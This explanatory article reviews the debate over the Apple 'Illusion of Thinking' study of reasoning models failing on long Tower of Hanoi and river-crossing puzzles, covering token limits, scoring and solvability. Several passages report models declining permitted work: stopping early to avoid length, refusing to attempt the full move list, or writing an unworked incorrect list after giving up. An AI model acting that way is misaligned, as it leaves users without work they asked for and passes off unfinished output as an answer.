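# Why reasoning models fail on long exact executions such as the Tower of Hanoi

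## What is the Tower of Hanoi, and why is it used to test reasoning models?

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The French mathematician Édouard Lucas introduced it in 1883. It has long been a common example in programming courses because a very short procedure solves it for any number of disks.

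Since June 2025 the puzzle has also been central to a dispute about artificial intelligence. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) reported that language models built for step-by-step reasoning solve small towers but fail almost completely on larger ones, even when the prompt includes the procedure for solving them. Much of the argument that followed concerns details of the puzzle, such as how fast the solution lengthens as disks are added and what counts as a mistake.

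### The rules and the number of moves

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs, numbered 0, 1 and 2 from left to right. The disks are numbered from 1 (the smallest) to n (the largest) and start on peg 0 in order of size, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole tower to peg 2. Each move takes the top disk from one peg and puts it on another peg, which must be empty or have a larger disk on top.

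Shojaee and colleagues had the models write each move as three numbers: the disk, the peg it leaves and the peg it goes to. For example, `[1, 0, 2]` moves disk 1 from peg 0 to peg 2. Their prompt included an example solution for three disks. The table below follows that solution move by move, listing the disks on each peg from bottom to top.

| Move | Written as | Peg 0 | Peg 1 | Peg 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
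| start | | 3, 2, 1 | empty | empty |
| 1 | `[1, 0, 2]` | 3, 2 | empty | 1 |
| 2 | `[2, 0, 1]` | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | `[1, 2, 1]` | 3 | 2, 1 | empty |
| 4 | `[3, 0, 2]` | empty | 2, 1 | 3 |
| 5 | `[1, 1, 0]` | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | `[2, 1, 2]` | 1 | empty | 3, 2 |
| 7 | `[1, 0, 2]` | empty | empty | 3, 2, 1 |

Moves 1 to 3 carry the two smaller disks to the middle peg, move 4 carries the largest disk to its destination, and moves 5 to 7 bring the two smaller disks back on top of it. The same method works for a tower of any height. Moving n disks means moving the n − 1 smaller ones to the spare peg, then the largest to its destination, then the smaller ones back on top of it. If aₙ is the number of moves for n disks, then aₙ = 2aₙ₋₁ + 1, with a₁ = 1, which gives 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and so on.

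A tower of n disks takes aₙ = 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which Mneimneh (2019) proves by induction in *Simple Variations on The Tower of Hanoi*. If the formula holds for n − 1 disks, then aₙ = 2(2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1. Ten disks take 1,023 moves and twenty take 1,048,575. In the legend Lucas attached to the puzzle, priests are moving a tower of 64 golden disks, which would take about 585 billion years at one move per second.

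*Generalizations of the Hanoi Towers Problem* briefly proves that no method takes fewer moves. The largest disk has to move at least once. When it does, nothing can be on top of it and the peg it moves to must be empty, so all the smaller disks must be on the remaining peg. Getting them there takes at least aₙ₋₁ moves. After the largest disk's last move, the smaller disks have to be moved on top of it, which takes at least aₙ₋₁ more. The total is at least 2aₙ₋₁ + 1 moves, exactly the number that the method above needs. Mneimneh notes that the shortest solution is unique and that disk i makes 2ⁿ⁻ⁱ moves in it, so with ten disks the smallest makes 512 of the 1,023 moves and the largest makes one.

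### Two ways to produce the moves

The leaflet that came with the original game, reproduced in *The Tower of Hanoi* (Hinz, Klavžar and Petr, 2018), already describes the recursive method. Anyone who can move eight disks can move nine by moving eight to the spare peg, moving the ninth, and then putting the eight back on top of it. The method takes five lines in a modern programming language.

```
def solve(n, source, target, spare):
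    if n > 0:
        solve(n - 1, source, spare, target)
        print([n, source, target])
        solve(n - 1, spare, target, source)
```

The call `solve(3, 0, 2, 1)` prints the seven moves of the table in order. Shojaee and colleagues gave their models a slightly longer version of this function in pseudocode, which is structured English that computers don't run directly.

The short program relies on a fair amount of bookkeeping that doesn't appear in its code. Before it prints the first move for ten disks, it has started the ten-disk job, the nine-disk job inside that, and so on down to one disk. It has to return to each one at the right moment with the right pegs. A computer keeps track of these unfinished jobs automatically, but anyone who writes out the moves by hand has to do so some other way.

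The other standard method needs no such list. On odd-numbered moves, the solver moves the smallest disk one peg along in a fixed cyclic direction. On even-numbered moves, the solver makes the only legal move that does not involve the smallest disk. Until the tower is complete, there is always exactly one such move, because the smallest disk covers one peg and, between the other two pegs, only the smaller top disk can move (or the only top disk, if one peg is empty). The shortest solution must alternate in this way because two consecutive moves of the smallest disk could be replaced by one move or none, and two consecutive moves of other disks would undo each other.

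The direction in which the smallest disk cycles depends on the number of disks. With an odd number it goes 0 → 2 → 1 → 0, and with an even number it goes 0 → 1 → 2 → 0. In the three-disk table, disk 1 moves on moves 1, 3, 5 and 7, from peg 0 to 2, then to 1, to 0, and to 2 again. Each move in between is the only legal one that doesn't move disk 1. On move 2, disk 2 goes to the empty middle peg. On move 4, disk 3 goes to peg 2, which is empty. On move 6, disk 2 goes onto disk 3, because disk 3 is too large to go onto disk 2.

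A solver that picks the wrong direction makes only legal moves but builds the tower on the wrong peg. With three disks, for example, the direction meant for an even number of disks gives seven legal moves and a complete tower on peg 1 instead of the target peg. A checker therefore has to verify the final position as well as each move.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) uses the even-number form of this method in its prompts. In theory, the method suits a language model better than the recursion does, because the current position and the previous move are enough to determine the next move.

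### How a language model writes out a solution

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. According to Anthropic's *Models overview*, a million tokens is about 555,000 to 750,000 words, depending on the model. The model computes a probability for each possible next token based on its context, which is the prompt and everything the model has written so far. The maximum size of the context is called the context window.

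A model has no board to look at unless someone supplies one, so to write move 200 it has to work out where the disks are from the text in its context. In the Apple study, the answer lists only the moves, although the model may have written down the positions while working. Meyerson and colleagues asked for the resulting position along with each move.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out long working before it answers. The tokens of this working, here called thinking tokens, take up space in the context window even when the user cannot see them, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, they also count toward the output limit of the company's models, which is the largest number of tokens a model may write in one response. A model that thinks at length therefore has less room for the list of moves. Shojaee and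 colleagues allowed 64,000 tokens for thinking and answer combined. The output limit for OpenAI's 2026 model *GPT-6 Astra* is 128,000 tokens, within a context window of 1,050,000.

A model usually picks each token at random according to the tokens' probabilities, and a number called the sampling temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the likelier tokens. Each probability p is raised to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and the results are rescaled so that they add up to one. A temperature of 1, which the Apple team used for its main experiments, leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 end up with roughly 0.99 and 0.01. At zero, the model always takes the likeliest token, which removes the randomness, but the model still gets a token wrong whenever the likeliest one is wrong.

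### What the puzzle can test

Psychologists used the Tower of Hanoi to test people long before it was used on machines. According to an article in the mathematics magazine *Plus*, the puzzle is useful because it shows whether a person can look ahead and break a task into smaller ones, and because it is easy to vary. Early tests of language models followed the same idea. *SmartPlay* (2023), a set of games for evaluating models as agents, includes the puzzle to test planning, reasoning and error handling.

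Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, distinguish planning from execution, which matters for the later debate. Planning is deciding which steps to take and in what order, and execution is carrying them out. In their example, a program that books flights might plan to check the times, baggage allowance and reviews for every flight, apply any discounts, and then choose by cost and travel time. Even if the plan is sensible, the booking can go wrong because the program misreads one baggage allowance.

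A person who meets the Tower of Hanoi for the first time has to find a method and then carry it out. A model given the algorithm in its prompt mostly has to carry it out, though how much work remains depends on the algorithm. Recursive pseudocode gives the method, but the model still has to work through the recursion to find which disk moves next. A move-by-move rule leaves almost nothing to decide. *LEAD* (2026), which also puts the strategy in the prompt, divides execution into choosing the right move and working out the resulting position, and a model can get one wrong without the other.

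The puzzle works well as a test of execution. Every move is easy, so a failure on a tall tower is hard to blame on a difficult step. Adding disks increases the number of moves without changing the rules. Solutions can also be checked mechanically. The simulator of Shojaee and colleagues checks that each move in a model's list uses valid peg numbers, takes a disk from a peg that has one, names the top disk on that peg, and doesn't place it on a smaller disk. It then compares the final position with the goal. It also records where the first failure occurs, which a right-or-wrong score would not show. Because the shortest solution is unique and easy to compute, Meyerson and colleagues could pick steps at random from the middle of a long solution and measure how often a model gets a single step wrong.

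The task requires exact execution, meaning that one mistake spoils the whole attempt. This requirement comes more from how the researchers set the task than from the puzzle itself. A player at a real board can take back a poor move, and *SmartPlay* treats such repairs as part of the challenge. In the Apple study, the model submits a complete list of moves and gets no feedback. Suppose it starts the three-disk solution with `[1, 0, 1]` instead of `[1, 0, 2]` and carries on as before. The wrong move is legal, but the next one, `[2, 0, 1]`, puts disk 2 on top of disk 1, so the attempt fails. Shojaee and colleagues did not require the shortest solution, so a legal detour does no harm if the remaining moves are correct from the new position.

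Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so changing the number of disks gives only coarse control over the length of the task, although the Apple team and *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) both describe it as fine-grained. A full tower takes 127 moves with seven disks and 255 with eight, with no lengths in between. If a model's accuracy declines steadily over that range, a chart with one point per disk will make the decline look sudden.

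A more familiar complaint is that the models have seen the solutions in training. Shojaee and colleagues chose puzzles partly because problems from mathematics benchmarks may have leaked into the training data, but they grant that standard solutions to their puzzles are probably there too. This is a serious weakness in a test of planning, because a model may have recalled a correct five-disk solution instead of working it out. It matters much less in a test of execution, where the researchers want the model to know the method.

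Another objection is that five lines of code solve the puzzle perfectly. Shojaee and colleagues compare the test to an exam in which students must integrate by hand because the teacher, who already has the answer, wants to see the working. Meyerson and colleagues likewise reply that producing solutions is not the point. These replies seem right for a test of what a model can do without tools, though someone who only wants the disks moved should let the model write the program. Meyerson and colleagues also address the objection that most real work tolerates a few errors. They answer that some safety-critical systems do not, and that a task with no tolerance for error reveals rare errors that a more tolerant one would hide.

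### The other three puzzles

Because one well-known puzzle is a narrow base, Shojaee and colleagues used three more, and the later debate draws on all of them.

Checker Jumping starts with a row of n red checkers on the left and n blue checkers on the right, with one empty space between them. The player has to swap the two colours by sliding checkers into the empty space or jumping them into it over a single checker of the other colour. Checkers can only move forward. The shortest solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, which is 15 for three checkers of each colour and 24 for four.

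In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents must cross a river in a boat that holds two people in the small versions and three in the larger ones. No actor may be with another actor's agent, on either bank or in the boat, unless the actor's own agent is there too.

In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of lettered blocks into a given arrangement and may move only the top block of a stack. The Apple version starts with two stacks and ends with one stack that alternates blocks from the two. The length of the shortest solution grows roughly in proportion to the number of blocks.

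## Did the models fail because they ran out of room to write?

Lack of room explains the failures on towers of thirteen disks or more, because the list of moves alone is longer than the 64,000 tokens that Shojaee and colleagues allowed most of their models. But accuracy collapsed at seven or eight disks, where the complete list takes up less than a twentieth of that budget. The sizes in between are harder to judge, because some models stopped working through the puzzle long before they reached the limit.

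### How many tokens a solution takes

The objection that the models ran out of room to write appeared within days of the paper. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)*, quotes a Twitter user called Lisan al Galib, who reran the Tower of Hanoi test with the original prompts and counted about ten tokens per move. A short paper, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Opus and Lawsen, 2025), then made the same argument. "C. Opus" is Anthropic's language model Claude Opus, which did much of the drafting, and Alex Lawsen worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The Decoder reported that Lawsen has since said the paper was a joke and full of errors. But other people made the argument seriously, so it needs an answer.

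Many of the digits, brackets and commas in a move such as `[1, 0, 2],` are separate tokens. At ten tokens a move, the list of moves for n disks takes about 10(2ⁿ − 1) tokens. The last column of the table divides the 64,000-token budget by the number of moves to give the average number of tokens available per move, including thinking.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Budget per move |
|---|---|---|---|
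| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 504 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 251 |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 125 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 63 |
| 11 | 2,047 | 20,470 | 31 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 16 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 8 |

The list of moves fits within the limit for twelve disks but not for thirteen. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, estimate eight tokens a move, but thirteen disks would then take 65,528 tokens, which is still too many. Opus and Lawsen put the limit for OpenAI's o3-mini, another of the models in the Apple study, at 100,000 tokens. That is enough for thirteen disks but not for fourteen, which would need 163,830. The Apple study originally went up to twenty disks. Failures at sizes where the list doesn't fit are not evidence about reasoning, and Shojaee and colleagues removed everything above twelve disks from the Hanoi experiments when they revised the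 paper.

In practice, models run out of room with slightly fewer disks, because thinking uses the same token budget. The Apple prompt includes an instruction to write out the complete list of moves for every solution the model explores while thinking. A model that writes the list once in its thinking and once in its answer can finish with eleven disks but not with twelve, which would take 81,900 tokens. If it also records the position of the disks after every move, it uses far more than ten tokens per move, and the 63 tokens per move available at ten disks may be too few. With eight disks, a model would have to write the whole list 25 times to use up the budget.

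The first version of Opus and Lawsen's paper arrived at a much lower limit. It assumed that the required format made the model write the full sequence of moves again at each step, at about five tokens a move. The cost of a solution would then grow with the square of the number of moves:

T(n) ≈ 5(2ⁿ − 1)²

By this formula, six disks take 19,845 tokens, seven take 80,645 and eight take 325,125. A model limited to 64,000 tokens could manage six disks, and o3-mini could manage seven. The paper gives slightly higher limits, seven to eight disks for the 64,000-token models and eight for o3-mini, but these don't follow from its own formula. If the formula were right, the models would have run out of room at almost exactly the number of disks where they collapsed, and the objection would have explained the main result.

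The format doesn't require this, however. The final answer lists each move once. The model is told to include a complete list for each solution it tries in its thinking, so token use depends on the number of attempts, and the list isn't repeated at every move. Lawsen dropped the quadratic assumption in the revised version, which uses ten tokens a move and linear growth. Lawsen now puts the limit at twelve or thirteen disks and concedes that the collapse comes well before that.

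Khan and colleagues used linear growth from the start, but they were wrong to write that their limit of thirteen disks corresponds to the failure points in the Apple study, because thirteen disks take about 32 times as many moves as eight.

### Cut off, stopped or wrong

A response can score zero because it hit the output limit partway through the list of moves, because the model stopped early on its own, or because the model wrote a wrong move. The Apple study counts all three the same way in its accuracy figures, although they have very different implications. Opus and Lawsen quote a model from Lisan al Galib's replication that stopped early, writing that the pattern continues, "but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

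Other people who ran the prompts saw similar behavior. Lawrence Chan (2025), in *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning*, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the main models in the Apple study. With nine or more disks, the model wrote that the task needed too many tokens to do by hand and gave the correct algorithm. It then produced an incorrect list of moves without working them out. Chan also tried a later model, Claude Opus 4, in Anthropic's chatbot app, and it regularly refused to attempt the full list.

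Goedecke (2025), in *The illusion of "The Illusion of Thinking"*, tried some of the same prompts on DeepSeek-R1, which shows its thinking. With ten disks, the model calculated that it needed 1,023 moves, wrote that generating them all by hand "is impossible" and started looking for a shortcut. With fewer disks, it wrote that the job would be tedious, even when the system prompt told it to work through the sequence, but then did the work. Goedecke concludes that past eight or nine disks, the test measures whether a model can find a shortcut rather than whether it can carry out the sequence.

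Chan's example is hard to classify. A checker records a wrong move in the answer, but the model had already stopped working through the puzzle when it wrote the list. An outright refusal may not appear in the Apple data at all, because Shojaee and colleagues kept only responses that followed the requested format, which included a sequence of moves.

At seven and eight disks, the evidence suggests that the models failed because they made wrong moves. The most direct evidence is in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025), which repeated the single-answer test with up to eight disks. Su and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, DeepSeek V3.1 and DeepSeek-R1, with a limit of 30,000 tokens, less than half of the Apple budget. No response reached the limit, but accuracy still fell to near zero. They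 also repeat the quadratic formula from Opus and Lawsen's first version, but note that actual token use stayed below it. Neither Chan nor Goedecke describes a model giving up on towers this small.

From nine to twelve disks, the failures are probably a mix of slips and abandoned attempts. Nobody has published a count of each, which would require reading the responses one by one. Chan suspects that the Apple team did not read theirs closely enough to notice the problem. At thirteen disks and above, a model limited to 64,000 tokens either stops early or gets cut off.

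### What the Apple team's reply leaves open

Shojaee and colleagues answer the length objection in an appendix to the revised paper. They point out that the collapse begins at around 100 to 200 moves, well within the output limit, and that the first wrong move comes early, typically within the first tenth of a ten-disk solution. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, had already made the first point in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*. He granted that the limit matters at twelve disks and that the Apple paper should have dealt with it, but noted that the models also failed at eight disks, where 255 moves suffice.

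This reply succeeds for eight disks but is weaker for ten. With ten disks, the early error rules out the simplest version of the objection, in which a model writes correct moves until it runs out of space. But a list that a model writes after giving up, like the ones Chan saw, would also go wrong early, so the position of the first mistake can't show whether the model gave up or was working carefully and slipped.

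The reply also says little about the fall in thinking tokens. In the Apple study, models use more thinking tokens as the puzzles grow, up to roughly the size at which accuracy collapses. Beyond that they use fewer, although most of the budget is still unused. Shojaee and colleagues interpret this as a fundamental limit on how far thinking scales with difficulty, while the critics interpret it as models giving up. Goedecke thinks the model notices how many steps it needs and declines to start, and Chan calls the behavior a sign of good judgment. Khan and colleagues compare it to a person sensibly putting little effort into a task that looks hopeless, and they object that the study has no human results for comparison.

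Goedecke and Chan have evidence from models that wrote down their reasons for stopping. Their explanation fits the Tower of Hanoi well but is harder to apply to the other puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues found the same rise and fall in thinking across most of their experiments, including puzzles with much shorter solutions. Models already do badly on River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, too few for the length of the answer to be a reason to give up. Goedecke added a note to the post conceding that this was the best counterargument from readers. The differences between models also fit the explanation poorly. The drop in thinking is steepest in o3-mini, whose thinking outsiders can't read, and mildest in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that Chan observed giving up.

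Even when models do give up, it is unclear whether they could have finished. Goedecke concedes this about DeepSeek-R1 with ten disks, but expects that training or better prompting could make a model persist. A model that stops because the task is "error prone", as Claude Opus 4 told Chan, may be right that it would probably make a mistake. If so, the model does give up, but the underlying problem is still that it can't execute a thousand moves reliably.

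### Asking for a few moves at a time

A more direct test of the length objection is to shorten the answer required for a tower of the same height. If the output limit causes the collapse, shorter answers should let the models solve taller towers.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, split the puzzle across several requests to Google's reasoning model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each request asked for a fixed number of moves, starting from the position the model had last reached. They ran ten trials at each size from three to ten disks. Success declined as the towers grew, and the model failed consistently from about eight disks, so splitting the task did not change the size at which performance collapsed.

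Their comparison is rough because they tested a different model as well as a different method, setting Gemini's results against Apple's for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, which they estimated from the published charts. Ten trials also leave a wide margin of error, since a model that succeeds a quarter of the time has about a 6% chance of failing all ten. Still, Gemini did not do well on eight and nine disks, where a model limited mainly by the length of its answers should have.

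Splitting the task doesn't reduce the number of moves that have to be right, and it may make each stretch harder. A model that writes the whole solution can follow the recursion from the start or recite a list from its training data, but one that begins at move 64 has to work out from the position where it is in the larger plan. The team took its prompts from the Apple study with small changes, and they state the rules but leave the strategy to the model. Meyerson and colleagues supply a move-by-move strategy with every request and get very different results.

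The same experiment may help explain the fall in thinking. Total token use dropped from eight disks upward, but Dellibarda Varela and colleagues warn against reading much into that, because a run that fails early uses few tokens. They prefer the average number of tokens per request, which also rose with the size of the tower and then fell once the model could no longer solve it. Every request asked for the same number of moves, so the length of the answer can't explain the drop. They suggest that the model implicitly recognizes a hopeless task. It could be reacting to the number of disks in the position, though the token counts alone don't show that.

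In a second experiment, the team had two copies of the model solve the puzzle together. The copies shared a memory and took turns proposing the next few moves, and each worked out the current position from its partner's latest moves. They began to struggle at four disks, which take 15 moves. In most trials neither copy broke the rules, but the pair moved disks back and forth without reaching the goal. Token use stayed high even on towers they couldn't solve.

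These runs failed with plenty of room left to write. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues infer that the two models kept trying because they took the task to be solvable. It seems at least as likely that the models lacked a shared plan. Legal moves are easy to find in this puzzle, but progress depends on a consistent plan, such as always moving the smallest disk in the same direction. Two solvers who each start a new plan on their turn can undo each other's work indefinitely.

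### Giving the model a board

Khan and colleagues blame the whole text-only setup, of which the output limit is one part. They argue that the models fail at execution in a restrictive interface rather than at reasoning. They use the term "agentic gap" for the difference between what a model can do in this setup and what it can do with tools such as code execution.

Their own tests use River Crossing. Without tools, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini failed all but the trivial versions and sometimes answered that solvable puzzles were logically impossible. With a Python interpreter, both o4-mini and GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, solved versions with up to five pairs. On a version with twenty pairs and a boat for four, GPT-4o used its code to carry out a flawed plan without detecting the flaw. The first plan from o4-mini was also flawed, but the model simulated it, found the error,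 switched to a correct method and checked the result.

These few chat sessions don't include the Tower of Hanoi. They do show that a model that can test its work may recover from a bad plan. But because the interpreter also takes over the execution, the tests can't show whether the models would execute a long solution correctly if they had a better interface but still had to choose every move themselves.

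Su and colleagues connected Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 to a simulated Tower of Hanoi. Each model could call one function to move the top disk from one peg to another and a second function to end the game. The simulator blocked illegal moves and returned the new position after each call. The model also saw its full move history at every step. It therefore never had to write a long answer or keep track of the disks, and it could undo a wrong move.

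Both models failed on smaller towers with the simulator than when they wrote the whole solution at once. They tended to fall into loops, returning to positions they had already visited. In about 40% of these returns at eight disks, the model repeated a continuation it had already tried from that position.

Su and colleagues also compared the models' choices with those of a perfect player and of a player who picks at random from the two or three legal moves in each position. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two players choose each move with the same frequency and 1 when their choices never overlap. As the towers grew, the models' choices moved further from those of both players, which means the models made more mistakes but weren't guessing. Su and colleagues conclude that the models follow fixed habits, which succeed when they happen to match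 the solution. They suggest that single-answer tests may overstate a model's ability for the same reason, since it can reproduce a memorized list from beginning to end.

The study ran each test once, so chance may have influenced where the collapse appeared. Its prompt gave an example and told the model to keep moving until it reached the goal, but didn't explain how to choose a move. More importantly for the Apple results, the runs with the simulator used the ordinary versions of the two models, and Su and colleagues only suggest that reasoning models might behave the same way. The experiment is good evidence that a board and unlimited turns are not enough on their own, but it doesn't show that reasoning models would gain nothing from them.

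Both studies shortened the answers but left the model to work out its path through the puzzle. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) instead gives the model a rule for which disk to move. The model writes the move number in binary, and the position of the rightmost 1, counted from the right, is the number of the disk. Move 4, for example, is 100 in binary, so disk 3 moves. The paper always uses ten disks and asks only for the first c moves, so the answer can grow one move at a time while the tower stays the same. With short answers and a simple rule, a model has little need for a shortcut. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew, following the curve that the paper's error model predicts for accumulating small random mistakes.

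## Were all the puzzles solvable, and was the scoring fair?

Some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. In the first version of the Apple study, Shojaee and colleagues tested six or more pairs with a boat too small to get them across, and counted the results as model failures. The mistake doesn't explain the collapse, because the models were already failing at three pairs, a solvable case. The scoring was strict and in places poorly documented, but it is unlikely to have produced the main result.

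### River Crossing with six or more pairs

The Apple team used a two-person boat for two or three pairs and a three-person boat for more. Opus and Lawsen pointed out that six or more pairs can't cross in a three-person boat. They relied on Efimova's *River Crossing Problems* (2018), which proves this for an older form of the puzzle where the agents are jealous husbands and the actors are their wives.

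The reason is the number of seats in the boat. An actor may be with another agent only when their own agent is there too, so once there are agents on both banks, each bank holds only complete pairs. From such a position, the boat can take either complete pairs or all the agents from one bank. A boat for three has room for only one complete pair, and Spahn and Zeilberger (2022) point out in *Variations on the Missionaries and Cannibals Problem* that sending one pair over and one pair back makes no progress. All the remaining agents therefore have to leave the starting bank in a single trip.

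At most three agents can make the first trip that splits the agents between the banks, so at most three pairs end up on the far bank. One pair then has to bring the boat back, which leaves two pairs there. If all three agents go back instead, they undo their own trip. With five pairs in total, the three agents now on the starting bank fit in the boat, but with six pairs there are four agents on that bank, which is one too many.

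Opus and Lawsen write that models scored zero for correctly recognizing that these puzzles were unsolvable, but they give no example of a model doing so. A response that only said there was no solution would have had no list of moves, so the Apple team's format filter would probably have removed it before scoring. An answer of "impossible" also isn't reliable evidence that a model recognized an unsolvable puzzle, since Khan and colleagues got the same answer from o4-mini for puzzles that do have solutions.

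Shojaee and colleagues removed all sizes above five pairs when they revised the paper. They say the dynamics of the puzzle change at those sizes, which is an oddly indirect way to correct the mistake. Their main defense is better, because removing the impossible sizes doesn't change where the collapse occurs. The models they tested fail at three pairs with a boat for two, which takes 11 crossings, and the first illegal move comes as early as the fourth.

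The revised paper also reproduces some of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking on a puzzle with only two pairs. The model rejects several legal positions, including one because actor 2 is with agent 1 and without agent 2, although agent 2 is on the same bank. It then judges a plan correct even though the plan breaks the rule by having agent 2 join actor 1 while agent 1 is across the river. This puzzle can be solved in five crossings, so neither an impossible instance nor a long answer explains the failure.

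Shojaee and colleagues suggest that examples with more than two pairs are scarce on the web, so the models may not have memorized any. Such scarcity is hard to believe for three pairs. Efimova traces the three-couple puzzle to a collection by Alcuin from about the year 800, and notes that researchers have used it and its missionaries-and-cannibals version to illustrate AI methods since the early 1960s. The wording with actors and agents may be rarer, though, and a model that has memorized a solution to another version still has to translate it into those terms.

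### The retest with solvable puzzles

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the River Crossing test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable puzzles. The puzzles had 2 to 100 pairs and boats for 2 to 4 people, and they ran each one ten times. For each puzzle, the table gives a number of crossings that is enough to solve it.

| Pairs | Seats in the boat | Crossings | Result for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
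|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 5 | little trouble |
| 3 | 2 | 11 | little trouble |
| 4 | 3 | 9 | much harder |
| 5 | 3 | 11 | hardest |
| 6 or more | 3 | no solution | not tested |
| 100 | 4 | 197 | little trouble |

The abstract reports success with over 100 pairs, but the largest test had exactly 100, and it used a boat for four. The extra seat allows a simple repeating solution in which two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back, until everyone is over. Each round trip adds one pair to the far bank and the last trip delivers two, so n pairs need 2(n − 2) + 1 = 2n − 3 crossings, the formula Spahn and Zeilberger give.

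The same pair can bring the boat back every time. Pairs 1 and 2 cross, pair 1 returns, pairs 1 and 3 cross, pair 1 returns, and so on. Only complete pairs travel, so no crossing breaks the rule about agents. A model that has found the pattern only has to keep track of which pair is next.

Success on this puzzle is still some evidence of ability. A model has to find the pattern first, and GPT-4o failed to find a working one for 20 pairs even with a Python interpreter. The model then has to write 197 crossings without error, which is more than the number of moves for seven disks in the Tower of Hanoi and not much less than the 255 for eight, where Gemini failed consistently. Length alone evidently doesn't make Gemini fail when each line follows from the previous one by a trivial rule. But the result doesn't show that it could solve a large puzzle that required planning.

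On the puzzles that both studies cover, Gemini had little trouble with a boat for two, so not all reasoning models of 2025 shared the failure at three pairs. But with four or five pairs and a boat for three, it used the most tokens and did worst. In the middle of the five-pair puzzle, three agents have to cross, one pair has to return, and three agents have to cross again.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues attribute the difficulty at five pairs to a shortage of solutions. In the missionaries-and-cannibals version, Spahn and Zeilberger count 25 shortest solutions for five pairs, and 361 for seven or more pairs with a boat for four. Scarcity can't be the whole explanation, because the three-pair puzzle with a boat for two has only 4 shortest solutions and Gemini found it easy, perhaps because it is the classic version. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also write that a boat for three leaves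 more room for error with more than five pairs, but by their own rule for solvability those puzzles have no solution.

### The scoring rules

Shojaee and colleagues' all-or-nothing scoring is reasonable for a test of exact execution, but it makes accuracy fall steeply even when models make only slightly more mistakes per move. It also gives the same score to a response that fails immediately and one that slips near the end. The position of the first wrong move, typically around move 50 of 255 for eight disks, partly makes up for this, but it doesn't show whether the error was an isolated slip or part of a complete breakdown.

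The filter on answer format is harder to judge because the paper doesn't report how many responses the filter removed. The stated plan was to collect 25 responses per puzzle size, so every accuracy should be a multiple of 4%. But the paper reports that DeepSeek-R1 scored 18.2% on the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks and 44.1% on Blocks World with four blocks. The first figure would fit 4 correct answers out of 22, if the filter removed three responses. The second requires at least 34 responses, which is more than planned. The number of responses must have varied, but readers can't tell by how much.

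The filter probably made the models look better, since many of the responses it removed would otherwise have counted as failures. The team's software also strips comments and standardizes move notation before checking the moves, so small formatting errors shouldn't have caused a model to fail a puzzle.

The original prompts for Blocks World and Checker Jumping used the word "minimum" to ask for the shortest solution, but the checker accepted any valid one. Opus and Lawsen also object that finding a shortest solution in Blocks World is NP-hard, meaning no known method does it efficiently for every large arrangement, though finding a reasonably short one is easy. A model that took the prompt literally might have spent its effort looking for the shortest solution when any valid one would have passed.

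They are right that the prompt and the checker should have matched, but the mismatch probably mattered little. In Checker Jumping the word changes nothing, because checkers can't move backward and so every complete solution has the same length. Each red checker has to pass each blue one, which takes n² jumps, and the remaining distance takes 2n slides.

In Blocks World, NP-hardness describes the worst case, whereas the Apple team used one regular family of arrangements. With an even number N of blocks, a simple routine solves any of them in 2N − 1 moves:

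1. Move every block of the first stack except the bottom one onto the second stack.
2. Move the bottom block to the empty space.
3. Put the other blocks back on top of it, which restores their original order.
4. Build the goal by taking blocks alternately from the two stacks, starting with the second.

Shojaee and colleagues removed "minimum" from the prompts in the revised paper, which still reports a collapse in both puzzles.

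### Counting moves as a measure of difficulty

The Apple team also compared the four puzzles by the number of moves they require. The models solved more than half of the Tower of Hanoi puzzles that take about 100 moves but consistently failed River Crossing puzzles that take about 10, which the team presents as surprising. Opus and Lawsen reply that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, because the next move in the Tower of Hanoi takes almost no thought, while Blocks World offers many possible moves at each step.

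The revised paper largely accepts this. It describes the move count as a way to track a model within one puzzle, and it attributes the differences between puzzles mostly to what the models saw in training. Shojaee and colleagues add that River Crossing can't be harder to search than the Tower of Hanoi at these sizes, and the counts of legal positions support this. By Efimova's classification, River Crossing with three pairs has only 44, counting the boat on each bank separately, while the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks has 3⁸ = 6,561.

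But a solver who knows the method for the Tower of Hanoi doesn't need to search, so the puzzle mainly tests execution. River Crossing with three pairs mainly tests planning, unless the solver remembers the answer. A model can be good at one and bad at the other, which is how it can make 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only 4 in River Crossing. Even within River Crossing, the number of moves can be a poor measure of difficulty if the boat's capacity changes, as Gemini's results with 5 and 100 pairs show.

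### Asking for a program

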